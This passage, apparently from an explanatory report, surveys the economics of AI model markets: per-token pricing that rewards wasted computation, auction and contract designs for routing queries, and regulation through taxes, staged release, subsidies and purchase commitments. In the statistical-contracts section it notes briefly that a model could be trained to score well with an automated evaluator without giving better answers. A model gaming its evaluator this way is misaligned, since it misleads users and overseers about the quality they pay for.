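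| Provider 2, low | 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | 10.00 | 12.50 | −10.60 | 2.50 | −8.10 |

The user always prefers provider 1, because provider 2's best offer is worth only $0.38. Provider 1 can therefore use high compute without losing the customer, which quadruples its profit. But the extra accuracy is worth $0.40 and costs $0.75 to produce, so social welfare falls by $0.35.

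In the general game, each provider chooses a compute level for each kind of task, and its payoff is

payoff = share of queries × (price − cost)

Prices per token are fixed, and more computation always brings in more profit per answer. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that the market has an equilibrium, and that providers reach it if they keep switching, one at a time, to more profitable levels of computation. If users always choose the best offer, the provider that can offer the most value for money serves all of them in equilibrium. It uses as much computation as it can while still offering more value than any rival could, so the amount wasted depends on how much better its best offer is than its rivals'. If provider 2 could make an offer worth $0.60, provider 1 would have to go back to low compute to keep the customer.

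This result depends on the fixed prices. If provider 1 could set a separate price for this task, it would use low compute and charge just under $1.03. Its profit would be about $0.77, and it would waste nothing. But providers usually charge the same price per token for every task, so they can charge more where they face little competition by using more tokens.

To estimate the loss, Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated markets in which small open-weight models answered school maths questions. They took token prices from public lists and assumed each price was 25% above cost. With nine ordinary models, which could each try a question up to 64 times, social welfare at equilibrium was 16% below the best achievable. With three reasoning models, it was 0.6% below.

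The first figure depends heavily on what a right answer is worth. The paper values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.008, but its totals make sense only if $0.008 is the value of a fully accurate answer. The wasted computation cost less than a tenth of a cent per question, which is a lot compared with 0.8 cents but would hardly matter if a right answer were worth a dollar. Artola Velasco and colleagues, however, report similar patterns at other values.

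### An auction for each task

Their remedy is a reverse second-price auction, in which sellers compete for a buyer and the runner-up's bid determines the winner's pay:

1. A user gives the platform some queries that are typical of a task.
2. Each provider chooses a compute level and bids a price, together with the quality it expects to deliver, measured in money.
3. The platform gives the task to the provider whose quality minus price is highest.
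4. The user pays the winner its quality minus the net value the runner-up offered.

Suppose provider A's answer is worth 10 cents to the user and costs 4 cents to produce, while provider B's is worth 8 cents and costs 3. If both bid their costs, A offers a net value of 6 cents and B offers 5, so A wins. A receives 10 − 5 = 5 cents and makes a profit of 1 cent, which equals its marginal contribution. The user keeps 5 cents of value, the same net value B offered.

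Provider A can't raise its pay by bidding a higher price, because its price affects only whether it wins. If it bid more than 5 cents, it would lose a profitable query. If it bid less than its cost, it might win a query at a loss. Its pay rises by one cent for each extra cent of quality, so it has no reason to add computation that costs more than the quality it adds. Providers could exaggerate their expected quality, but the platform can check the answers, and an extension of the auction uses these checks to make honest estimates the most profitable.

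In the earlier example, provider 1 would now choose low compute, and social welfare would rise from $0.80 to $1.15. But the user would keep only $0.50, the net value provider 2 would offer, which is slightly less than the $0.55 left under posted prices. The auction guarantees the best outcome for the user and providers together, but the user's share depends on the runner-up's offer.

The simulated auctions did benefit users. The table gives the results in thousandths of a dollar per question.

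| Market | User's value after paying | Price | Providers' profit | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary models, posted prices | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 5.8 |
| Nine ordinary models, auction | 7.1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.3 |
| Three reasoning models, posted prices | 7.1 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| Three reasoning models, auction | 7.3 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 7.4 |

With the ordinary models, the number of attempts per question fell from 16 to two. Part of the gain came from better matching. The simulated users often chose a worse provider under posted prices, while the auction always chose the best one. Better matching also explains why users gained in the market with reasoning models even though the price rose.

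### Why an auction can steer investment

The auction also affects which models providers have reason to build. If provider A increases the value of its answer from 10 cents to 12 at the same cost per query, its pay rises from 5 cents to 7, its profit from 1 cent to 3, and social welfare from 6 cents to 8. Profit and social welfare both rise by 2 cents, so A will make the improvement whenever it costs less than 2 cents per query, which is also when the improvement is worth making for society.

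If answers cost nothing to produce, the near-copy and the specialist from the first section would earn their marginal contributions in such an auction, 0.067 and 0.233 per query respectively. The runner-up's bid provides an estimate of what users would have received without the winner, and the weighted win rate includes no such estimate.

Economists call this kind of problem the hold-up problem. A company that invests before it has agreed on a price may invest too little because it worries that its customers will take most of the gain. *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem* (Rogerson, 1992) considers any number of parties that invest first and then have to agree on a joint decision. It shows that, under several different assumptions about who knows what, there are contracts that lead to the best possible investments and the best decision.

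Bergemann and Välimäki (2002), in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, studied participants who can secretly gather information before they take part in a mechanism. They proved that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a general form of the second-price auction, gives participants the right incentive to gather information and then produces the best allocation if values are private, meaning that what one participant learns doesn't affect how the others should value the outcome. With common values, where it does, achieving both is generally impossible. A provider's own electricity costs are private, but if it pays to find out how difficult a type of query is, the result also helps predict how well its rivals will do.

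The incentive is correct for social welfare, but not for user welfare. When A improves its answer by 2 cents, the user still gets only 5 cents. If B improved its answer by half a cent, the user would gain half a cent at A's expense, but B would earn nothing, so it has no reason to do it.

Each provider's incentive is also correct only when the other providers' choices are taken as given. Suppose providers C and D each offer answers with a surplus (value minus cost) of 5 cents, and either could raise its surplus to 10 cents. This would cost 2 cents per query for C and 4 cents for D.

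| Who invests | Social welfare per query, after investment costs |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 |
| C only | 8 |
| D only | 6 |
| Both | 4 |

The best outcome, in which only C invests, is an equilibrium. So is the outcome in which only D invests, because C would earn nothing by matching D's improvement. If neither knows what the other is planning, both may invest, which is worse than if neither had. The payment rule doesn't prevent this. Providers would need to see each other's plans or have someone coordinate them.

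An auction with few bidders has other problems. If A had no rival, it would receive the full 10 cents and the user would gain nothing. If B were the only rival, the two could collude. B would ask for 8 cents, A would again receive 10, and they could share the extra 5 cents. Routers currently carry only a small part of all AI use, so a provider's other income may influence what it builds more than its income from routers does.

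### When the platform has to learn quality and cost

A provider may not know what a new customer's queries will cost to answer, and a platform may not know how good the answers will be. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) presents an auction in which both learn as they go. The user sets a minimum average quality, and the platform looks for the cheapest provider that meets it.

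The paper illustrates the possible saving with two providers whose answers are equally good. One charges $0.06 for a token that costs it $0.01 to produce, and the other charges $0.07 for a token that costs it $0.04. With posted prices, the user pays $0.06 per token. If the providers competed for this task, the first would only have to lower its price to $0.04, because the second would lose money below that.

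The platform works through the user's queries one at a time:

1. At the start, every provider answers one query and receives the maximum payment, a fixed amount that no query costs more than.
2. Before each later query, the providers bid what they now expect an average query to cost them.
3. The platform scores every answer and keeps each provider's average score. It excludes a provider only if that average is below the threshold by more than an allowance for chance.
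4. If a remaining provider has answered too few queries, it gets the next one and again receives the maximum payment.
5. Otherwise the lowest bid wins, after a discount for providers with fewer answers. The winner receives the highest amount it could have bid and still won, up to the maximum payment.

The allowance for chance is

β(m) = √( ln(2π²Nm² / 3δ) / 2m )

where m is the number of answers from that provider, N is the number of providers, and δ is the acceptable probability of an error. With four providers and δ set at 5%, the allowance is 28 percentage points after 100 answers and 3.5 points after 10,000. The platform therefore needs a lot of queries to exclude a provider that is just below the threshold.

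Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of queries that go to anyone other than the cheapest qualified provider shrinks towards zero. The average payment approaches the second-lowest cost among qualified providers. At best, the gap shrinks roughly with the inverse cube root of the number of queries, so halving it takes about eight times as many queries. Both results assume that at least two providers qualify and that providers bid their current estimates of their costs.

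According to the paper, a provider that doesn't know how many queries are left, or how its rivals perform, maximizes its worst-case profit by bidding its estimate. If it knows the number of queries, it may gain by bidding differently, but the gain per query becomes very small in a long series.

The auction was tested on 70,000 simulated queries from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K (school maths) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The providers served small open-weight models, and their costs were again estimated from public prices by assuming a 25% markup. The payments in the table are averages towards the end of the run.

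| | School maths | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 9 | 4 |
| Providers above the threshold | 3 | 2 |
| Threshold (share of right answers) | 76.4% | 14.5% |
| Payment above the winner's cost, without step 4 | 71% | 10% |
| Payment compared with the winner's list price, without step 4 | 37% higher | 12% lower |
| Payment compared with the winner's list price, with step 4 | 51% higher | 10% lower |
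| Share of queries that went to the cheapest qualified provider | 96% | 97% |

The auction found the right provider in both cases, but it saved the user money only in science, where the runner-up's cost was close to the winner's. In maths, the other qualified providers were much more expensive to run, so the winner could earn a large margin. The payments hadn't yet settled, but according to the theory they would eventually be about 71% above the list price in maths and 6% below it in science.

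Learning was also slow. The best provider became the most frequently chosen after about 10,000 queries in maths and 30,000 in science, where one unqualified model was only 3.7 percentage points below the threshold. The theoretical guarantees would have required about 64,000 and 154,000 queries, respectively. The user pays for this learning, but Rontogiannis and colleagues suggest that providers could share the cost.

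The threshold is a bigger limitation than the speed of learning if the aim is to influence what providers build. Suppose the user in the example with A and B accepted any answer worth at least 8 cents. B would win because its cost is lower, and social welfare would be 5 cents instead of 6. A would gain nothing by raising its answer's value to 12 cents. The auction suits a company that knows what standard it needs, but it rewards providers only for reaching that standard and cutting costs, so they have little reason to build a better model.

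### Other auctions for queries

Providers' predictions and a platform's evaluations can both be wrong. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction in which each provider reports its cost and its chance of giving an acceptable answer. If an automated evaluator accepts the winner's answer, the winner receives the answer's value minus the runner-up's expected surplus. If the evaluator rejects it, the winner pays that surplus. With a value of 20 and a runner-up surplus of 4.81, the winner receives 15.19 or pays 4.81, so it bears the risk of failure. Providers do best by bidding honestly on what the evaluator will accept, so the evaluator's mistakes affect who wins. The loss of welfare is provably at most proportional to the size of the errors. On six benchmarks with 11 models, the auction balanced cost and accuracy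 better than five conventional routers, though the lead was sometimes tiny (0.785 against 0.783 on MMLU).

When different models can handle the steps of a task, changing provider between steps means that the new one has to process all the earlier text again. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a mechanism that accounts for this and under which providers earn the most by reporting their costs honestly. STAR also uses the likely range of each provider's costs to reduce the user's expected bill. In one synthetic test with very different cost distributions, the bill was 27% lower than in an auction that also rewarded honest reports but minimised costs. The work itself cost 15% more, so users gained at the expense of social welfare. STAR uses quality only to decide which providers may bid for each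 step.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) considers a simpler design. Providers bid for the right to answer a query, and the winner pays its bid, then collects a reward that depends on quality. Bidders offer less than the query is worth to them, so the best one sometimes loses, which can reduce welfare by up to 37% in theory. In simulations with 110 models from EmbedLLM, a dataset of scored answers to more than 30,000 prompts, the loss was only about 1%, compared with 11% from choosing the best model for each broad type of prompt. The auction did well because several models were usually close to the best. When one strong model faced three weak ones, the loss rose to 5.1%, and replacing a weak model with a second strong one reduced it to 0.8%. A platform could also enter a model of its own to keep bids high. These results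 take the models as given. The argument about investment doesn't carry over exactly, because a winner's profit no longer equals its marginal contribution.

### When users can't see which model answered

All these auctions assume that the platform can check what it is buying, at least on average. But a provider runs its models on its own computers. It could charge for its best model but send some queries to a cheaper one, or run a compressed version of the model it advertised. It could also report more tokens than the answer needed. Any model sometimes gives a poor answer, so one bad result doesn't prove that the provider cheated.

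Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, consider a user who has a long series of queries and can score each answer, but can't see how a provider produced it. The providers' prices per token are public. By definition, an honest provider in this model just covers its costs, so it can profit only by using a cheaper model or overstating the number of tokens. The user announces a mechanism with four phases:

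1. Every provider answers a batch of test queries, and the user calculates the average value of its answers minus what they cost.
2. The provider with the best result gets most of the remaining queries, as long as its average stays close to the runner-up's test result. If it falls too far below, this phase ends early.
3. The providers get another batch, which nobody checks. The main provider gets this batch only if it completed the second phase.
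4. All providers get a last set of unchecked queries, whose number depends on their test results.

The unchecked queries are the reward for earlier good behaviour. Cao and colleagues expect providers to use their cheapest models and charge for the longest possible answers in the last two phases. For a million queries, the settings in their simulations imply test batches of about 4,000 queries per provider, so providers answer most of the queries in the second phase.

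Cao and colleagues prove that honesty in the test phase is close to optimal for every provider, whatever its rivals do. The best provider then supplies just enough value in the second phase to match the second-best provider. The user gets almost as much value as an honest second-best provider would have given, which is the same benchmark as in the second-price auction. The shortfall per query shrinks as the number of queries grows.

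They also prove that no mechanism can guarantee much more. Suppose the best provider would give the user 6 cents per query if it were honest, and the runner-up would give 5. A mechanism that makes near-honest play almost optimal can't guarantee the user an average of even 5.1 cents over a long series of queries. The same is true of 5 cents plus any other fixed fraction of the difference. A much better provider can always behave as if it were only slightly better than the runner-up, and the user would have to reward it with additional queries to make it reveal its full quality. With enough possible levels of quality, these rewards would require more queries than the user has.

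In simulations, three providers competed to solve network flow problems. Each had three models, and the strongest was OpenAI's GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The best provider earned more from the predicted strategy than from five alternatives, including always being honest and always cheating. When all providers followed the predicted strategy, the user's total benefit stayed close to the second-best level as the number of queries rose from one million to two million.

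The theory requires that a provider's spending on a better model always improves answers by more than it costs. In the market that Artola Velasco and colleagues describe, extra computation often costs more than it is worth, so this wouldn't hold there. Cao and colleagues also assume that providers don't collude, that they know how good their models are, and that the user doesn't cheat, for example by misstating the number of test queries to get better service.

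### Contracts that pay for evaluated results

A user without a long series of queries, or with only one suitable provider, could instead base payment on an automated evaluation of each answer, such as a set of tests for a piece of code or a grade from another language model. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) shows which payments make it worthwhile for a provider to use its best model.

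Suppose the best model costs 4 cents per answer and passes the evaluation 90% of the time, while a cheaper one costs 1 cent and passes 60% of the time. The provider receives a fixed amount for each pass and nothing for a failure. Using the best model costs 3 cents more and raises the chance of payment by 30 percentage points, so the payment must be at least

3 / (0.9 − 0.6) = 10 cents per pass

The user then pays 9 cents per answer on average, of which 5 cents is profit for the provider. If a passing answer is worth 12 cents to the user, the best model creates more surplus per answer than the cheap one (6.8 cents against 6.2). But the user would choose the cheap model, because they keep only 1.8 cents under this contract and could keep 6.2 cents by paying 1 cent per answer for the cheap model.

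With two models and a pass-or-fail evaluation, the lowest average payment that works is

average payment = extra cost of the best model / (1 − cheap model's pass rate / best model's pass rate)

On a harder task with pass rates of 45% and 30%, the average payment would still be 9 cents. In an experiment with code-generation tasks, Saig and colleagues likewise found that payments depended on the models' relative success rates, not on task difficulty. If the pass rates were closer, at 90% and 80%, the average payment would rise to 27 cents. A noisy evaluator can also raise the payment if it makes the models look more alike.

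The payments are high partly because Saig and colleagues don't allow negative payments. If the provider in the example received 5 cents for each pass and paid 5 cents for each failure, it would earn 4 cents on average with the best model and 1 cent with the cheap one. Each amount would just cover that model's cost, so the user could get the best model for 4 cents. Chen, Xin and colleagues allow this kind of penalty in their auction and suggest that providers could pay into a reserve in advance to cover it.

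A user also doesn't know exactly how much a provider would save by switching models. Saig and colleagues therefore design cost-robust contracts, which work for any saving up to a known limit. If the limit in the example were 5 cents instead of 3, the payment per pass would have to be 16.7 cents. They prove that finding the best such contract is equivalent to finding the best statistical test of whether a score came from the promised model or a cheaper one. Scores that are stronger evidence for the promised model earn higher payments. In experiments based on public benchmarks, robust contracts cost only slightly more than contracts designed with full knowledge of costs.

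For a conversational task graded by another language model, the best robust contract in which payments never fell as scores rose had three levels: nothing for a poor answer, a standard fee for an ordinary one and a higher fee for an exceptional one. That would be simple enough to put in a commercial agreement. However, the calculation assumes that both sides know how often each model earns each score and that the provider's models are fixed. A provider that could train a model to score well with the evaluator might earn the higher fee without giving the user a better answer.

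### Do working routers use these rules?

These studies propose rules for routers, but none reports that a router has adopted them. According to Rontogiannis and colleagues, providers on existing platforms typically charge a fixed price per token, although some routers let providers compete on their rates. Chen, Xin and colleagues say that commercial routers such as OpenRouter and Requesty mostly predict for themselves which model will do well, instead of asking providers to bid on their expected quality. A router that sends more queries to better models rewards quality indirectly, but the provider earns the same per token whether its answer was slightly or much better than the next best answer.

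Providers may also resist an auction. In the simulated market with nine ordinary models, the auction cut their profits by 28%, and a provider that can sell directly at its own prices doesn't have to take part. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest that users would join first, because they usually gain, and that providers would follow to reach them. A first trial would probably work best with a large volume of similar programming tasks that have automated tests. The platform could then score answers cheaply and would have enough queries to tell the providers apart.

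## What can regulators change through taxes, subsidies and rules?

A router's payment rules affect only the providers that sell through it, but a government can change what every provider in its market earns. It can make customers more sensitive to price or quality, pay part of a provider's costs, tax the harm a model does, limit how many people can use it, or promise to buy a model that doesn't exist yet. Most of the formal research is about how much companies will improve an existing model, how widely they will release it, or what they will charge for it.

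### Why lower prices can mean lower quality

Harvey and Thomson Reuters both sell AI legal assistants that they built by fine-tuning OpenAI's models on their own legal data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a market of this kind, with one provider and two downstream firms that compete for customers.

The provider first sets a fee for each unit of data used in fine-tuning and another for each query the finished product answers. Each firm i then chooses how much data V_i to use, which gives its product a quality of q_i = α + V_i, where α is the quality of the provider's base model. Finally, the firms set their prices, and the demand for firm i's product is

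d_i = 1 − p_i + q_i − θ_p(p_i − p_j) + θ_q(q_i − q_j)

where j is the rival. The number θ_p measures how readily customers switch to a cheaper rival, and θ_q how readily they switch to a better one. Fine-tuning costs the provider c_F V_i² in computing power, and preparing the data costs the firm c_V V_i².

A regulator can raise θ_p by making prices easier to compare, as the US Federal Trade Commission did when it required Ticketmaster to show the full price of a ticket upfront. This lowers prices and the profit on each sale, so a firm gains less from the customers that a better product would attract, and it fine-tunes less. Spence's work on regulated prices found a similar loss of quality. Here the provider partly offsets that loss by charging less for fine-tuning.

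The table applies the model to invented values. It compares weak and strong price competition (θ_p = 0.5 and 1) with cheap and expensive computing (c_F = 0.1 and 1.1). The other values are θ_q = 1, c_V = 0.85 and α = 0.

| | Cheap computing, weak competition | Cheap computing, strong competition | Expensive computing, weak competition | Expensive computing, strong competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
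| Product price | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Quality added by fine-tuning | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.272 | 0.260 | 0.170 | 0.184 |
| Downstream firms' total profit | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| Provider's profit | 0.521 | 0.510 | 0.413 | 0.429 |

When computing is cheap, firms fine-tune a lot, so quality can fall a lot, and consumer surplus (user welfare net of prices) falls despite the lower price. When computing is expensive, firms do little fine-tuning anyway, so the lower price matters more, and customers, firms and the provider all gain.

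Qian and colleagues prove that more price competition lowers consumer surplus when c_F + 2c_V is below a certain threshold and raises it when the sum is above that threshold. More quality competition always raises consumer surplus. It also benefits the provider, but downstream firms lose because they have to spend more to keep up with each other. A regulator can encourage quality competition by punishing false claims about what a product can do, so that customers can tell which product is better.

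More competition on quality doesn't help users in every market, as Wei and colleagues showed with their game. In the supply-chain model, quality is a single number that matters equally to every customer, so a firm can't improve its product for some people at the expense of others.

### When a computing subsidy is worth its cost

If the government pays part of the provider's computing bill, the provider charges less for fine-tuning, so firms use more data and customers get better products. Qian and colleagues call a subsidy cost-effective if it raises consumer surplus by more than the government spends, and prove that a subsidy can meet this test only when c_F + 2c_V is low enough.

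In the example with weak price competition, a 30% subsidy raises consumer surplus by $1.02 for each dollar spent when computing is cheap, but by only $0.71 when it is expensive. Even when computing is cheap, a subsidy that covered the whole bill would raise consumer surplus by only $0.96 per dollar.

| Policy | Low computing and data costs | High computing and data costs |
|---|---|---|
| More price competition | Consumer surplus falls | Consumer surplus rises |
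| More quality competition | Consumer surplus rises | Consumer surplus rises |
| Computing subsidy | Can gain more than it costs, if the rate isn't too high | Gains less than it costs |

Between the two extremes, price competition and subsidies may both work or both fail. As computing gets cheaper, the case for subsidies strengthens and the case for price competition weakens. The paper recommends subsidies and warns against price competition in health care and finance, where data is expensive to prepare, but the propositions it proves imply the opposite.

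The test for subsidies also leaves out profits, although much of the money becomes profit. In the example with expensive computing, the 30% subsidy raises the sum of consumer surplus and profits by about $1.56 for each dollar spent. A government that cared about social welfare might therefore approve a subsidy that fails the test, unless raising the money through taxes did too much damage elsewhere.

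The analysis holds the base model's quality fixed, so the results concern how well firms adapt a model, not which model the provider builds. It also includes only one provider, and a second would limit how much of a subsidy the first could keep.

### Taxing harm to other people

A model can also harm people who never use it, for example by helping criminals commit fraud. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study how a government should deal with such harm when nobody yet knows how large it is. This question goes beyond user welfare, because a model may be worth its price to every user and still do more harm than good.

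In their model, a single developer has a finished AI system and decides how many of N households can buy it, first in the short run and then in the long run. Each household would pay up to u for it, after allowing for any harm it expects to suffer as a user. Each sale also causes an expected harm of h to every household, including those that don't buy. The developer itself suffers either nothing (χ = 0) or as much as one household (χ = 1). It sells if

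u ≥ χh

but a sale benefits society only if

u ≥ (N + χ)h

The obvious remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. If the developer pays for all the harm after it happens, and agrees with the regulator about the risks, its profit changes in step with social welfare, so it makes the best choice for society.

But AI developers and regulators often disagree about risk. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that even leading researchers disagree. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have called such fears overblown. Even an honest developer, if it is optimistic about risk, expects a small tax bill and so releases the system too widely.

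Suppose a system is worth $10 to each of a million households. The regulator thinks the harm to other people from each sale is equally likely to be $2 or $30, an average of $16, so it expects an immediate release to everyone to do more harm than good. But a limited release might show that the harm is only $2, and the system could then be released to everyone at a net gain of $8 per household. The developer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the harm is $30. Under a tax equal to the harm, it expects to pay $4.80 on each $10 sale, so it sells to everyone immediately.

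The regulator could instead charge $16 per sale in advance, based on its own estimate. The developer would then lose $6 on each early sale, which is also society's expected loss. However, the developer is more confident than the regulator that a test will go well, so it values the test more and makes it too large. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to the developer's beliefs. The regulator can't observe those beliefs, and if it asked, the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

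Shared beliefs wouldn't be enough if the developer couldn't pay for all the damage. If its payments were capped at its revenue of $10 per sale, its expected bill would be $6 even by the regulator's estimate, and it would again sell to everyone.

### Limited testing followed by a decision

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages:

1. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise, it limits sales to a number of users that it chooses.
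2. After the test, it either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

A larger test is more likely to reveal the harm but exposes more people to it. The chance that a test with μ users succeeds is (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number needed for certainty and α is between 0 and 1. The best test size is

μ* = κ × min{ (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), 1 }

where Λ is the expected later gain per household divided by the expected loss on each test user, multiplied by β/(1 − β), and β is the weight given to the long run.

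In the example, suppose that both periods matter equally, κ is 500,000 and α is one half. The later gain is worth $8 with a probability of one half, so Λ is 4/6. The best test then has about 222,000 users and a two-thirds chance of revealing the harm. The table compares the outcomes by the regulator's estimates.

| Rule | Early users | Expected gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| No tax or limit | 1,000,000 | −$12.0 million |
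| Tax on actual harm, developer agrees with regulator | 222,000 | $1.3 million |
| Tax on actual harm, optimistic developer | 1,000,000 | −$2.0 million |
| Tax in advance, optimistic developer | 500,000 | $1.0 million |
| Two-stage rule, optimistic developer | 222,000 | $1.3 million |

Without a tax or limit, the developer would keep selling even if the harm turned out to be $30, so society would expect to lose $6 million each period. A tax on actual harm would at least make the developer withdraw the system in that case.

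The two-stage rule works because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator. Each wants to sell to more people than the limit allows, so each sells exactly up to the limit, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes.

The advance tax does fairly well here, and a higher rate would bring the test closer to the right size. But the best rate depends on how optimistic the developer is, so no single rate suits every type of developer. The result that taxes fail applies only to taxes with a constant rate per sale. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax that confiscates revenue unless the developer sells exactly the right number would work as well as the two-stage rule, though such a tax is in effect a limit on sales.

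All these comparisons measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer were right about the risk, immediate release under the tax on actual harm would have an expected gain of $12.4 million, and the two-stage rule would achieve less than half of that. The rule therefore works well only if the regulator judges the risk well. It also works only if the developer can reverse the release. If a system can't be withdrawn, for example because anyone can download its weights, test results can't inform a later decision, and the regulator can only allow the release or forbid it.

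Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that liability works better when developers know much more than regulators about the risks and can pay for the damage. They also find that the two-stage rule still gives the best outcome if users overlook harm to themselves. But the rule doesn't encourage anyone to build a more useful system, because it only controls how many people get an existing one. It also doesn't reduce the price, because the developer still charges users everything the system is worth to them.

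### Paying for models the market would not fund

Taxes and limits can stop a provider from releasing a harmful model, but they don't help if nobody wants to build a useful one. In an earlier example, a model for a neglected field would benefit users by $40 million and cost rivals $10 million, but its provider would lose $10 million. A government or charity could cover that loss by promising the provider $10 million.

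A government could pay in advance, as with a research grant, or only for results. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation, calls these "push" and "pull" funding. A prize is a form of pull funding that pays a fixed sum to whoever meets a stated goal. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product, or to top up its price, if someone develops it and customers want it. The commitment adds a market test that a prize may lack, since a company gets little for a product that meets the specification if nobody uses it.

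The funder has to decide how much to promise. The Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?* explains that too small a sum attracts no serious innovators, while too large a sum wastes money. Suppose the model for the neglected field costs $30 million to build and, if it succeeds, would bring in $20 million and be worth $50 million to society. If success were certain, a top-up of $10 million would be enough. If the chance of success were 75%, the top-up would have to be $20 million, because the provider might spend its $30 million and receive nothing. At 50%, the top-up would have to be $40 million, and the project would no longer be worth funding, because its average value to society would be $25 million, which is less than it costs.

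The best-known commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and the scheme opened in 2009. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses they agreed to supply. In return, they had to keep supplying poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose.

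Supporters estimate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread through the same countries only as fast as the rotavirus vaccine, which had no advance market commitment. The comparison is informative but not conclusive, because the two vaccines also differed in other ways. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, critics say the commitment did little to lower prices until the Serum Institute of India introduced a rival vaccine. A pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, so the scheme is better evidence that a commitment can expand supply than that it can produce an invention. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) reviewed this scheme and the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, and found that such commitments show strong promise but need other measures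 alongside them.

Language models have a similar gap in supply. They train mostly on English and Mandarin text, according to Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*. The donors include the Gates Foundation and the governments of Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada. A purchase commitment could instead top up a provider's fee for each good answer in a language such as Hausa. To avoid rewarding providers for merely taking users from rivals, the top-up should depend on how much better the answer is than what Hausa speakers can already get.

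Verification would be harder than for a vaccine, which has to pass clinical trials. Providers could train their models for a public benchmark, so the funder would need questions the providers haven't seen or evidence from users. This may be why the concrete proposals so far are mostly for hardware. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney suggests a prize or purchase commitment for devices that would restrict data centres to running existing models instead of training new ones, and argues that funders can specify such technology in detail. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* announces an advance commitment to buy £150 million of novel AI chips.

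### How a provider that values welfare would set prices

Some providers say they pursue social benefit as well as profit. *Price of Intelligence*, an IMF working paper by Lehr and Restrepo (2025), works out what prices such a provider should charge. Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

A company with no close competitor makes the most profit when its price P and its marginal cost MC satisfy the Lerner rule,

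(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

where ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 on the right with a number M that reflects the company's aims. If the company values each dollar of benefit to households at μ dollars of profit and has no other social aims, M is 1 − μ. A company that also wants to protect workers from sudden wage losses has a higher M, which can exceed 1.

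They then simulate AI systems that could do the work of each of 525 US occupations at half the current cost. Each system has a single supplier, demand has an elasticity of 3, and μ is one half. The table shows how far prices exceed marginal cost.

| Provider's aim | At launch | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | About 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total benefit to households | About 15% | 20% |
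| Profit, household benefit, fairness and stable wages | 33% for the lowest-paid jobs, 15% for the highest-paid | 20% |

The first two providers raise their markups over time because workers leave the affected jobs and the AI system faces less competition. The third lowers its markup for the lowest-paid jobs because its concern for wages fades as workers move to other jobs. A provider that cared about profit and stable wages but not about users' gains would at first charge more than one that cared only about profit.

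Concern for poorer households barely changes the results, because low-paid workers don't all live in poor households. The average cashier, for example, comes from a household near the middle of the income distribution. Lehr and Restrepo therefore conclude that a provider with a lot of market power should usually price closer to cost. They oppose extra taxes on AI to protect workers, because high markups already restrict its use. Their analysis leaves out harm to third parties, so it doesn't conflict with the case for taxing that harm. If an AI system offers something new instead of replacing workers, the concern about wages disappears and the case for low prices is stronger.

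With the simulation's long-run demand, cutting the markup from 50% to 20% would nearly double sales, raise users' surplus by 56% and reduce profit by 22%. The simulation starts after the provider has developed the system, so it doesn't show how lower profits would affect investment. A provider that expected to barely recover its training costs with a 50% markup wouldn't build the system if it expected a 20% markup. It is therefore easier to justify lowering prices for an existing model than promising low prices for every future one.

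### What governments do now

Governments already use several of these instruments, though seldom in the form that works best in theory. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test systems under supervision before full release. Guerreiro and colleagues see this as close to their two-stage rule, but companies join sandboxes voluntarily, while the rule would require testing for any system that seemed risky enough.

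The United States has relied more on liability, which works like a tax on harm that has already happened. It has recently added testing before release. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, signed agreements to evaluate unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements almost two years earlier. The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) reported in July that the government was also negotiating benchmarks and timelines for new releases. Expert tests can find some dangers without exposing the public to them, but a limited release reveals more about how ordinary people will use a model. Companies sometimes limit releases themselves, as Anthropic did in April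 2026 when it gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model.

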